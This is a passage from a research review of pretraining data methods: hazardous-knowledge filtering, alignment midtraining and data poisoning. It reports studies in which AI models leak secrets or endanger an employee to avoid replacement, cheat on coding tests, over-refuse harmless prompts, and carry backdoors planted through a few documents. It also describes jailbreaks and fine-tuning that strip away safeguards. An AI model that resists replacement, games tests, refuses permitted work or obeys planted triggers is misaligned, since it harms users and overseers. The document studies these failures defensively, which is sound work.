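Olmo 3 beats Apertus by almost 15 points on German mathematics, so a model can evidently apply reasoning it learned mostly in English to German problems. Olmo 3 also does better on academic questions in German, though it scores 9.4 points lower on them than in English. It falls far behind Apertus on questions about everyday situations and likely continuations of a text, which depend more on familiarity with ordinary German.

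Nemotron 3 Nano and Soofi S are the most useful pair to compare, because they have the same architecture and almost the same English score on MMLU-Pro. Nemotron scores 4.5 points lower in German than in English, while Soofi S scores only 2.0 points lower. The additional German text in Soofi S's training may have helped it use more of the models' shared knowledge in German, although some of that text could have taught it the same facts directly.

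Local knowledge seems to benefit less. On questions from German regional and professional exams, Soofi S scored 61.2% and Nemotron 59.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 139 questions, in which case the difference would be two answers.

Web collections contain many of the same facts in several languages, so none of these comparisons can show whether a model transferred a fact from English or also learned it from text in the other language. A developer could separate the two by adding invented facts to the English training text alone, training otherwise identical models with 1%, 5% and 20% German, and asking about the facts in German. The results would show how much German a model needs before it can use facts in German that it has read only in English.

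## Removing hazardous knowledge from the corpus

Developers also remove some text that could help someone make a weapon. The papers and textbooks that improve a model's knowledge of biology and chemistry contain a small amount of such text. If developers remove it before training, the model may never learn what it teaches.

The usual alternative to filtering is to let the model learn everything and then train it to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge stays in the parameters, where a carefully worded prompt (a jailbreak) may bring it out. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train the refusals away. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have already done this to thousands of text models, and that developers cannot recall the copies. Unlearning methods try to erase knowledge from a finished model,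 but a little further training usually restores it. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the largest open test of filtering, argues that even a jailbroken model is of little use on a subject it knows nothing about.

### Screening documents in two steps

Running a strong classifier on every document takes a lot of computation, so developers can start with a simple word search. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a filter for knowledge related to biological threats. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject, and the researchers kept 6,178 that were rare enough in general biology. If a document contains two or more of these terms, it goes to a classifier with 395 million parameters. The classifier scores the document in chunks, and the filter rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. More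 than 91% of the web documents cleared the word search and didn't need the classifier, so building and running the filter took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

A filter can remove a harmless document (a false positive) or keep a hazardous one (a false negative). The word list includes "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses", so a university's page about a bioinformatics course that mentions coronaviruses has two matches. Without the classifier, the filter would delete it. A lecture that explains a hazardous idea in everyday words might have no matches and so never reach the classifier.

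In a test on 30,330 documents, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous ones but also flagged about 69% of the harmless ones. The 69% overstates the error rate on ordinary web text, because a third of the harmless documents were in the test only because the list had already flagged them. In the main training corpus, the list flagged 8.4% of all documents. When the researchers added the classifier and rejected only documents it rated as more likely hazardous than not, the filter removed 0.94%. If that is roughly the true share of hazardous documents, eight out of nine documents the list flags are harmless, because hazardous text is so rare that even a modest error rate on harmless text produces more false positives than correct flags.

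### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more academic text and instruction data in an annealing phase. Their strong filter used only the word list in both phases and deleted 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in annealing. Their weak filter was the same in the main phase but added the classifier in annealing, where it deleted 5.0%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones repeated a little of the remaining text.

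The table gives scores in percent. The hazard questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related questions, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazard-related questions, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

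When the models could not compare the answer options, the filtered ones scored about as well as guessing. When they could see the options, filtering removed about half of their lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead is probably test-taking skill, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of this benchmark. The researchers removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question, but other clues may remain. The questions are also harmless stand-ins, so they measure knowledge of the surrounding science, not the ability to help with an attack.

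General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's average was higher almost entirely because of a seven-point gain on one test, predicting the last word of a passage. With one run per filter, this gain is more likely noise than a benefit of filtering. The strong filter's drop on MMLU may be partly intended, because MMLU includes virology questions.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazard-related papers, over about 10,000 steps, and found them more resistant to this fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after training. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, but the filtered models learned nothing hazardous from it.

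The researchers also tried training the model on documents with false information about biological threats during the annealing phase. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the hazard scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers chose a small fine-tuned classifier and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice hazard test from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, this removed a third of the model's advantage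 over chance, with no significant loss on prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. The researchers tried several thresholds and reported this result for one they selected, so it may slightly overstate the filter's effect. They did not test fine-tuning.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model working from written instructions, had scored best of the classifiers on labelled examples. But when Chen and colleagues used it to double-check the small classifier's decisions, the hazard score rose slightly instead of falling. The labelled examples were written by language models and probably differ from real web pages. A developer that relied on classifier scores alone, without training any models, would have preferred the filter with the double-check.

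### Filtering individual tokens

Removing a whole document wastes harmless text when only one sentence is a problem. For example, an article about growing vegetables in water might mention illnesses spread by fresh produce. If a developer wanted a model without medical knowledge, a document filter would have to either keep the medical sentence or discard the whole article. A token filter can exclude just that sentence.

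In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this with medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a neighbouring subject to preserve. They tried two versions, loss masking and removal. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never reads them. To label tokens, Rathi and Radford looked for those that activated medical features inside an existing language model, then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels with less compute.

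For models with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering raised the loss on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Token filtering raised it to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation would have about 21 million parameters, fewer than any model in the main experiments, so the exact 1/7,000 figure probably depends on extending a fitted curve. The two methods differed less on medical exams. Models trained with either method scored near chance on two sets of questions, and token filtering gave lower scores than document filtering on one of them.

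*Bergson* (2026) provides some evidence that models learn much of their hazardous knowledge from a small part of the text. It fine-tuned a strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model on 130 million tokens, mostly hazard-related, and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's new knowledge. Leaving out the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss on hazard questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for leaving out a random 10%.

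Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the filter's threshold compensates by removing more text, but it also removes more of the knowledge the developer wants to keep.

### The cost of relearning

Resistance to fine-tuning matters only if restoring the removed knowledge costs more than an attacker can afford, and the computing cost is low. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one fine-tuning run like those in Deep Ignorance would cost less than $100. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, and trained models with up to 3 billion parameters. The filtering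 reduced performance on viral proteins with little effect on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored the lost performance for at most about $80.

O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker to be limited by data rather than computation. The hazard benchmark and its collections of papers cost over $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble than these stand-ins. But that sum includes writing and checking test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The protection depends largely on how much expert effort a useful collection would take, which is unknown.

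*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tries to make relearning harder by using some of the removed documents in training. After every 50 steps of normal training on filtered text, it adds one step that makes medical text harder to predict. The table shows results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns give the increase in loss on correct answers compared with an unfiltered model. The last column gives the number of medical fine-tuning tokens needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does.

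| Method | General knowledge | Biology | Medicine | Tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Relearning took 20 times as many tokens after suppression as after filtering alone, and suppression harmed biology performance less than token filtering or unlearning did. Still, the 2.09 million tokens needed for relearning are only about 0.01% of what these models saw in pretraining. By the end of longer attacks, the suppressed model had also lost its advantage over the token-filtered model on medical questions. Relearning took far fewer tokens here than in Deep Ignorance, probably because the goal was easier. A model can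 get much better at predicting medical papers just by adapting to their style, which doesn't help it answer questions.

### Dangerous text in the input

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user or a search tool adds to its input. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested their models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract this way, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

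The researchers reply that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help. This is reasonable when one paper answers the question, but less convincing when a capable agent can search hundreds of papers, notice what they have in common and plan the next step. In a later post, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and expects even aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

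The same weakness can be useful to a developer that offers its model only through its own service. The developer could train one filtered model for all users and give vetted researchers access to a database of the removed documents. The model would use its general reasoning skill to help those researchers work with the documents, and the developer would control who sees them.

### What legitimate science loses

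The unintended damage from filtering is mostly to neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that when their filter was too aggressive, it did the most damage to harmless chemistry and biology. Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep biology, but document filtering raised the loss on biology questions about a third as much as on medical ones. The ratio was almost the same for token filtering, so in this comparison it removed more medical knowledge without being clearly more selective. Rathi and Radford compared many thresholds and did find token filtering more selective, though they measured loss on papers rather than on exam answers.

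Benchmarks may also miss ways that filtering makes a model less useful to scientists. A change of a few points on a school-level biology test doesn't show whether the model can still help a vaccine researcher with a rare virus, and the removed documents are most likely to matter for that kind of work. Some knowledge, such as how to find flaws in software, is equally useful for attack and defence, and no classifier can tell from the text how it will be used.

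Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose storing hazardous knowledge in removable parts of the model. They added a small group of neurons for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. When they trained an 800-million-parameter model on virology text, they always updated the virology neurons but updated the shared parameters only half the time. Deleting a group then removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering the training data would have, and one training run could produce models with 16 different combinations of subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an earlier study of a related method, reported a better trade-off than filtering and more tolerance of wrong labels, but the method required more computation.

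Filtering could also make a model worse at refusing, since it has to recognise a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Token removal may help because it replaces medical tokens with a placeholder and the model still trains on the surrounding text, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

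### Larger models

The controlled experiments all use models far smaller than frontier models. MAI-Base-1's main phase took about 270 times as much computation as training a Deep Ignorance model, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in experiments by Rathi and Radford (up to 1.8 billion parameters), Maiwald and colleagues (up to 3 billion), and Roland and colleagues (up to 5 billion).

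Filtered models can become more capable in the filtered domain as they grow, even while the gap between them and unfiltered models widens. In the protein experiments, larger filtered models were better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, though they gained 36% as much from scale as unfiltered models did. For safety, how capable a filtered model is matters more than how far it trails an unfiltered model that nobody will release.

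At the same error rate, a filter also lets more hazardous text through in a longer training run. Suppose that 0.1% of a corpus is hazardous and the filter misses 2% of that hazardous text. Then 11 million hazardous tokens get through in a corpus of 550 billion tokens, and 600 million get through in a corpus of 30 trillion. The larger figure is about twice as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their fine-tuning attack. A model would learn less from these tokens scattered through the corpus than from concentrated fine-tuning, but large models also learn more from a few examples. Rathi and Radford consider it possible that the trend reverses for this reason. A capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless text, which no filter for hazardous documents would catch.

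OpenAI has published one relevant comparison of much stronger models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company trained its open-weight gpt-oss with CBRN filters from GPT-4o and about half the usual amount of several biology datasets. Compared with o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction, gpt-oss had about the biology scores that its general ability would predict. This suggests that halving the data has little effect on biology ability. It is weak evidence about removing nearly all of the hazardous papers, because half of the biology papers is still a large number.

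### Why later phases need the same care

If a developer filters only the main phase of training, later phases can reintroduce hazardous knowledge. In Deep Ignorance, 30% of the annealing mixture was academic text. The same classifier setting rejected 0.94% of documents in the main phase (about 3.9 million) and 2.02% in the annealing phase (about 1.8 million). The annealing phase therefore contained almost a third of the flagged documents but only an eleventh of the tokens.

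Text used late in training also tends to have more influence on the finished model, and a small amount of hazardous text is enough to matter. The 305 million tokens in the fine-tuning attack would be 0.6% of that annealing phase, and would equal about one in 4,000 of the 1.24 trillion science and mathematics tokens in MAI-Base-1's mid-training.

O'Brien and colleagues tried all four combinations of the single-step and two-step filters in the two phases. The average hazard score was between 29.9% and 31.0% each time, compared with 39.7% without filtering. Every combination filtered both phases, so the results don't show what happens when one is left unfiltered. Other researchers could test this with about a tenth of the compute of a full run, by starting from the released checkpoint of the filtered main phase and annealing it on unfiltered text.

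The filter may also need to change between phases. Later mixtures contain more exam questions, scanned papers and text written by models, and a classifier trained on web pages may not recognise hazardous knowledge in those forms. O'Brien and colleagues prepared for this by rewriting papers as lectures, exams and articles for the classifier's training data. Their corpus was in English, however, and an English word list would miss much of the hazardous material in a multilingual science collection. If a developer adds synthetic text from an unfiltered model, that text can also return the removed knowledge to the corpus.

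### What developers disclose

Public reports rarely give enough detail to judge a developer's filtering. Microsoft AI gives one combined total for its policy, adult-content and blocklist filters, so readers can't tell how much hazardous science they caught. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures measure the released model's behavior rather than its knowledge, and anyone who downloads Beam can change that behavior.

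Anthropic has published its filtering experiment, but its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used removable modules in any production model and may never do so. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a co-author of the Deep Ignorance study, calls the leading companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining and attributes the secrecy to competition and copyright risk.

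Developers of specialised biology models are sometimes more specific about what they exclude. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data of Evo 2, a model of genomes, exclude viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Such a rule is easy to state and check because each sequence is labelled with its species. Web pages have no equivalent label, so a language model developer would have to publish how much text it removed in each phase and how often its filter was wrong. Casper and colleagues point out that model cards often omit even the amount removed.

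## Shaping conduct through what the corpus says

Pretraining text affects how a model tends to behave as well as what it knows. Developers can influence this behaviour by labelling or rewriting harmful pages, or by adding documents about how an AI system should act. Such text clearly changes the answers models give to test questions. Its effect on long tasks with tools is less certain, because experiments have had mixed results and a little conflicting data later in training can reverse it.

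### How predicting text can teach a disposition

A model can predict what a person will say next better if it has some idea of who they are, such as the opinions and temper a writer has shown in the first half of a forum argument. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. The paper builds on the hypothesis that a model learns to imitate many personas in pretraining and that post-training assembles the assistant from them.

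In a simplified version of this idea, the probability that the assistant takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_k P(k \mid s)\,P(a \mid k, s)$$

Here $P(k \mid s)$ is how strongly situation $s$ evokes persona $k$, and $P(a \mid k, s)$ is how likely that persona is to take action $a$. Suppose a corpus describes two kinds of AI, an honest one that deceives people in 2% of tempting situations and a devious one that does so in 80%. If a prompt evokes the devious one with a weight of 30%, the assistant deceives people 25% of the time. Post-training on conversations might cut that weight to 5% and the rate of deception to 6%. But it may leave the weight at 30% in tasks that look nothing like those conversations, and there the assistant would still deceive people 25% of the time.

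*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that standard alignment training made a misaligned model safe on chat-like prompts but left it misaligned in agent tasks.

Good dispositions from pretraining can persist too. Minder and colleagues pretrained a model on text that often cited a constitution, a written list of the values the model should follow. They then removed every post-training example that cited a particular article and tested whether the finished model still cited it. Averaged over five articles, the model did so 21% as often as it did with the full post-training data. A model pretrained without the constitution never cited the missing articles.

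### Labels, rewritten pages and refusals

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made an early attempt to build human preferences into pretraining. In conditional training, a program scores each passage for a quality such as toxicity and puts a marker for good or bad text in front of it. The model still learns from the bad text, but learns to associate it with the bad marker. When using the model, the developer starts the output with the good marker. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, note that building preferences into pretraining gave less toxic output than fine-tuning did in models with about 100 million parameters.

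*Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) went further and changed the text itself. Sam and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, describe three methods:

- A language model rewrites harmful pages, keeping the useful facts and explaining why the behaviour is dangerous. A guide to stealing passwords might become an account of how such scams work and whom they hurt.
- The most harmful pages become conversations in which a user asks for something dangerous and the assistant declines, gives its reasons and sometimes offers a safe alternative.
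- A tag for unsafe content appears at random points in harmful pages, at about 5% of token positions, so the model learns to predict the tag when text turns harmful.

The tag is also useful after training. A procedure called SafeBeam has the model write several continuations in parallel and drops any that the model is likely to follow with the tag.

Minder and colleagues inserted comments into harmful pages without changing the original text. A language model read each page up to a random point and wrote a short first-person reflection on it in light of the constitution. The comments covered all the pages that a classifier had rated harmful and an equal amount of harmless text, so that the persona would not appear only next to harmful material. They averaged 53 tokens each and totaled 2.7 billion tokens in a run of 500 billion. The same marker introduced the comments in pretraining and the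 assistant's replies in post-training.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. In tests by Minder and colleagues, the published *Safety Pretraining* model refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, while small versions of their own model refused 14% to 17%. When they applied their own post-training to the *Safety Pretraining* base model, the rate fell to 17.3%, but jailbreaks succeeded more often. Much of the excess refusal therefore came from post-training rather than the pretraining data.

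### Documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

The web also contains much material about AI, including films about murderous computers and research on models that deceive their developers. A model trained on this material may learn to associate AI with deception, and then deceive when told that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, known as self-fulfilling misalignment, in *Alignment Pretraining*, using four models with the same size and token budget as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

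The first model, taken from that study, was trained on ordinary text. For the second, a blocklist removed documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the documents in the main phase. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents (5 billion tokens in the main phase and 0.5 billion in mid-training). The third model's synthetic documents showed an AI behaving badly in a high-stakes situation, while the fourth's showed it considering the bad option and choosing the good one. The synthetic documents imitated research papers, news stories, lectures, textbooks, science fiction and film summaries.

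To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The worse action would help an AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or protect its goals. In one question, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the official specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The score is the share of questions on which the model chooses the worse action, averaged over eight ways of presenting each question.

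The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the misalignment rates before post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
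| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good conduct worked almost as well on situations they didn't cover as on those they did, so the model had not just memorised answers. But Claude wrote both sets of questions, and both ask for a choice between two actions. A model that has learned to recognise the option a virtuous AI would pick does well on both, even if it would act differently when given no options.

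The evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment itself is weaker. Adding millions of documents about bad conduct raised the rate by only 6 points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. The filtered model is better evidence, since its rates were 14 and 18 points lower than the ordinary model's.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training: 2.15 million conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The differences shrank but did not disappear. Given a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good-conduct documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad-conduct documents also did better than the ordinary one. Most of the safety examples in this post-training dealt with users asking for harmful help rather than with an AI's own deception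 or pursuit of power, so post-training aimed at these faults might have closed more of the gap.

Adding the documents late took much less text. Two further models were each trained on 0.5 billion tokens of good-conduct documents, one during mid-training and the other in an extra billion tokens at the very end. Before post-training, the documents had the largest effect when added at the very end. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout and 15.2% for the one trained on them only at the end, with an eleventh as much synthetic text.

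Average scores on seven capability tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The model trained on the documents throughout lost 11 points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these drops may be due to chance.

### Whether answers predict conduct

A model that picks the honest option in a questionnaire may still cheat on a coding task. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that such tests examine a language model alone, while an agent also has tools, a memory and a program that runs the model in a loop, so the results are unlikely to carry over to agents.

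OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this with the documents from Tice and colleagues. OpenAI trained one copy of a base model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini on 340 million tokens of good-conduct documents, another on the same amount of bad-conduct documents, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, using reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and question answering, but gave them no safety training.

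The three models still ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues, though the differences were smaller. The good-conduct and bad-conduct models scored about the same on conversations chosen to elicit deception and on most other chat tests, and neither scored below the model without extra documents. The bad-conduct model did better on one chat test, and the good-conduct model did better on a blackmail scenario. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on agent tasks, which included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating.

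OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may work by making the model more familiar with misconduct, which later training can then discourage. This would also explain why Tice and colleagues' model did better after post-training when it had been trained on bad-conduct documents. The result is a serious problem for the claim that a model takes on the character described in its training data. But other documents, or more than 340 million tokens of these, might still help.

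Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found a large effect on agents. They wrote a specification of how a model should think about its own replacement, trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on documents discussing the specification, and then fine-tuned them on simple conversations that followed it. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and has a chance to leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The rate of such actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%.

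These documents explained the model's own rules, and later training used conversations that showed it following them, whereas OpenAI used stories about other AIs and no later training in good conduct. Li and colleagues found that neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the result of using both. They also wrote the specification to discourage self-preservation, the fault the test measures. One of the models reached almost the same result without the documents when it was fine-tuned on 80,000 examples that included reasoning, so heavy post-training may make the documents unnecessary.

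Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the point where the method fails. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

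Replacing 164 of those examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. The two versions seemed the same in conversation, where both showed knowledge of the charter and gave answers that favoured following rules over making a profit. The reverse also happened. A model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but this fell to 46% when 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

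The documents also helped less with rules that the fine-tuning did not demonstrate. Adherence to two such rules rose from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain shrank when the documents described those rules without showing anyone applying them. Baines and colleagues ran most versions once, in a simple invented setting, so the exact percentages may not hold in other settings. But in real post-training data, probably more than 2% of examples reward something other than the stated values.

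K2-Horizon's safety tests show a similar gap between words and actions. In the Institute of Foundation Models' chat tests, its flagship averaged 0.976 out of 1 for refusing harmful requests. When given tools, the model fully refused 84% of malicious requests in the category where wording made the intent plain, but only 23% of those that involved running malicious code. When the harmful instructions were hidden in a web page, file or tool output, it gave at least partly usable help with them in 25 of 40 tasks. The chat and tool tests used different requests, so they don't measure the gap exactly. The institute attributes the gap to the model recognising the vocabulary of an attack better than the meaning of an action.

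### Early, late or continuous exposure

Developers would prefer to add safety text late in pretraining, since they could then revise it without repeating the whole run. The best time to add it depends on the measure. The percentages in the table show how far into pretraining the safety text began.

| Measure | What did best | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned replies to adversarial prompts | Throughout | *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) |
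| Following a constitution, choices in moral dilemmas | From the start | Minder and colleagues |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Late text was enough | Minder and colleagues |
| Questions about AI conduct, before post-training | Late | Tice and colleagues |
| The same questions, after post-training | Throughout, by 2 points | Tice and colleagues |
| Harmful text, ordinary generation | From 20% or 60% | Sam and colleagues |
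| The same, after fine-tuning on mathematics | From about 20% | Sam and colleagues |
| Harmful text, with SafeBeam | From the start | Sam and colleagues |

The first row comes from experiments with conditional training. Using the markers throughout training always worked better than using them only for the last 330 million tokens, and tended to work better than using them only for the last 1.6 billion.

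Minder and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison, because their early and late models learned from the same tokens. At 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the model with early comments made risky choices in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the model with late ones. At 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the advantage was only 4 points. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the difference is a reason not to dismiss early data because of small runs. The advantage in dilemmas also depended on post-training that used the same style of reflection as pretraining. Because small models often hedge or refuse in free text, Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed options, so the objection to questionnaires applies here too.

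For jailbreak resistance, however, late comments worked at least as well as early ones, perhaps because recent text strengthens the refusals that post-training then teaches. Those refusals were shallow, since every model became easy to jailbreak when Minder and colleagues suppressed the internal signal behind refusal. Even then, the models with early comments still did better on values.

Sam and colleagues varied when safety text began in 600-billion-token training runs of 1.7-billion-parameter models. Until then, the models read only pages rated safe, so a later start meant both less safety text and a longer stretch without harmful pages. Models that started on safety text 20% or 60% of the way through training did best in ordinary generation although they had seen less of it, so the amount of safety text can't explain their lead. SafeBeam gained from the longest exposure, perhaps because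 it needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful content. But when attackers optimised a string of characters to break the model, starting at 20% or 60% worked better even with SafeBeam.

Tice and colleagues got nearly the same results after post-training from late insertion as from continuous exposure, but late insertion used much less text, which favours it as the more efficient option. None of these studies held the learning rate constant to separate the effect of when safety text is added from the effect of the learning-rate schedule on all late data.

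On this evidence, late text is enough to strengthen refusals, while broader values seem to benefit from exposure throughout. A developer could do both, as Minder and colleagues did by showing the comments throughout and again at the end. Their model had both the strong values of early exposure and the jailbreak resistance of late exposure.

### Whether to remove toxic text

Developers may have reason to keep some hateful and abusive pages in pretraining data, even if models learn conduct from text. According to Tice and colleagues, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that toxic text helps a model form a clear internal representation of bad output, which developers can then use to correct the model. A model that has seen very little abuse may have only a vague representation of what it should avoid.

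Sam and colleagues report that the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of their four in ordinary generation. Its training data also lacked all the refusals and explanations, so the result doesn't show that the model needed the toxic pages themselves.

In one of their smaller experiments, Minder and colleagues kept the comments on harmful pages but stopped training the model to predict the pages themselves, which it still read as context. Its constitution score fell almost to that of a model without comments. Commenting on only harmful or only harmless pages also worked less well than commenting on both. A model seems to learn more from bad text together with a judgement on it than from the judgement alone.

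The case for removing dangerous knowledge, discussed in the previous section, is stronger than the case for removing abusive text. A model has to recognise insults to avoid writing them, but it can recognise a request for a pathogen recipe without knowing a working one. Developers could therefore label or comment on abusive text and still filter out detailed instructions for weapons. The main drawback of keeping abusive text is that the base model can produce it. This matters most for open-weight models, since anyone can undo the later correction with further training.

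### A small number of planted documents

Outsiders can also put text into a corpus by publishing it where crawlers will find it. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that the number of planted documents needed to implant a hidden behaviour, such as a particular response to a trigger phrase, stayed nearly constant across the model sizes they tested. Larger models train on more text, so the attack worked on them with a smaller share of planted documents.

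A huge corpus therefore doesn't protect a model by diluting an attack. An attack that takes 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up one token in 30 million in MAI-Base-1's main phase and one in 150,000 in its long-context phase. If success depends on the number of documents, both phases are exposed, and a rule that ignores any source below a certain share of the mixture would miss the attack in either.

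Small late phases are also vulnerable because little training follows that could remove the behaviour. They often rely on a few specialised datasets, so one compromised supplier could be enough to introduce it. A very low learning rate, such as MAI-Base-1's at that point, would reduce the effect. A small phase is easier to inspect, and a developer could check the origin of every document in it.

The experiment by Baines and colleagues, in which 164 examples reversed a model's priorities, is consistent with this finding, although those were fine-tuning examples and not planted web pages. Whether a similarly small, fixed number of good documents could implant good conduct is an open question, which Tice and colleagues list for future work.

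### Agent data and reward hacking in K2-Horizon

K2-Horizon could have learned bad habits from the unchecked agent trajectories in its mid-training data. Through the later stages of training, the Institute of Foundation Models tracked the flagship's behaviour on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a live command-line session.

| Behaviour | End of mid-training | After reinforcement learning | Released model |
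|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 37.8% | 46.1% | 70.2% |
| Attempts with a loop of repeated interruptions | 12.9% | 11.6% | under 1% |
| Rejected responses per attempt | 1.49 | 3.26 | 0.11 |

The loops occurred when a command seemed to hang and the model kept trying to cancel it. The institute traced the fix to particular training examples. In one part of the mid-training data, the terminal showed no change on 446 turns, and the agent never responded by waiting. In the sessions used for the final fine-tuning, the agent waited 70.1% of the time, and the released model learned to wait too. This is good evidence that a model copies specific habits from agent data and can fail to learn a useful habit that the data lacks. But these habits concern competence, and the institute did not track honesty in the same way.

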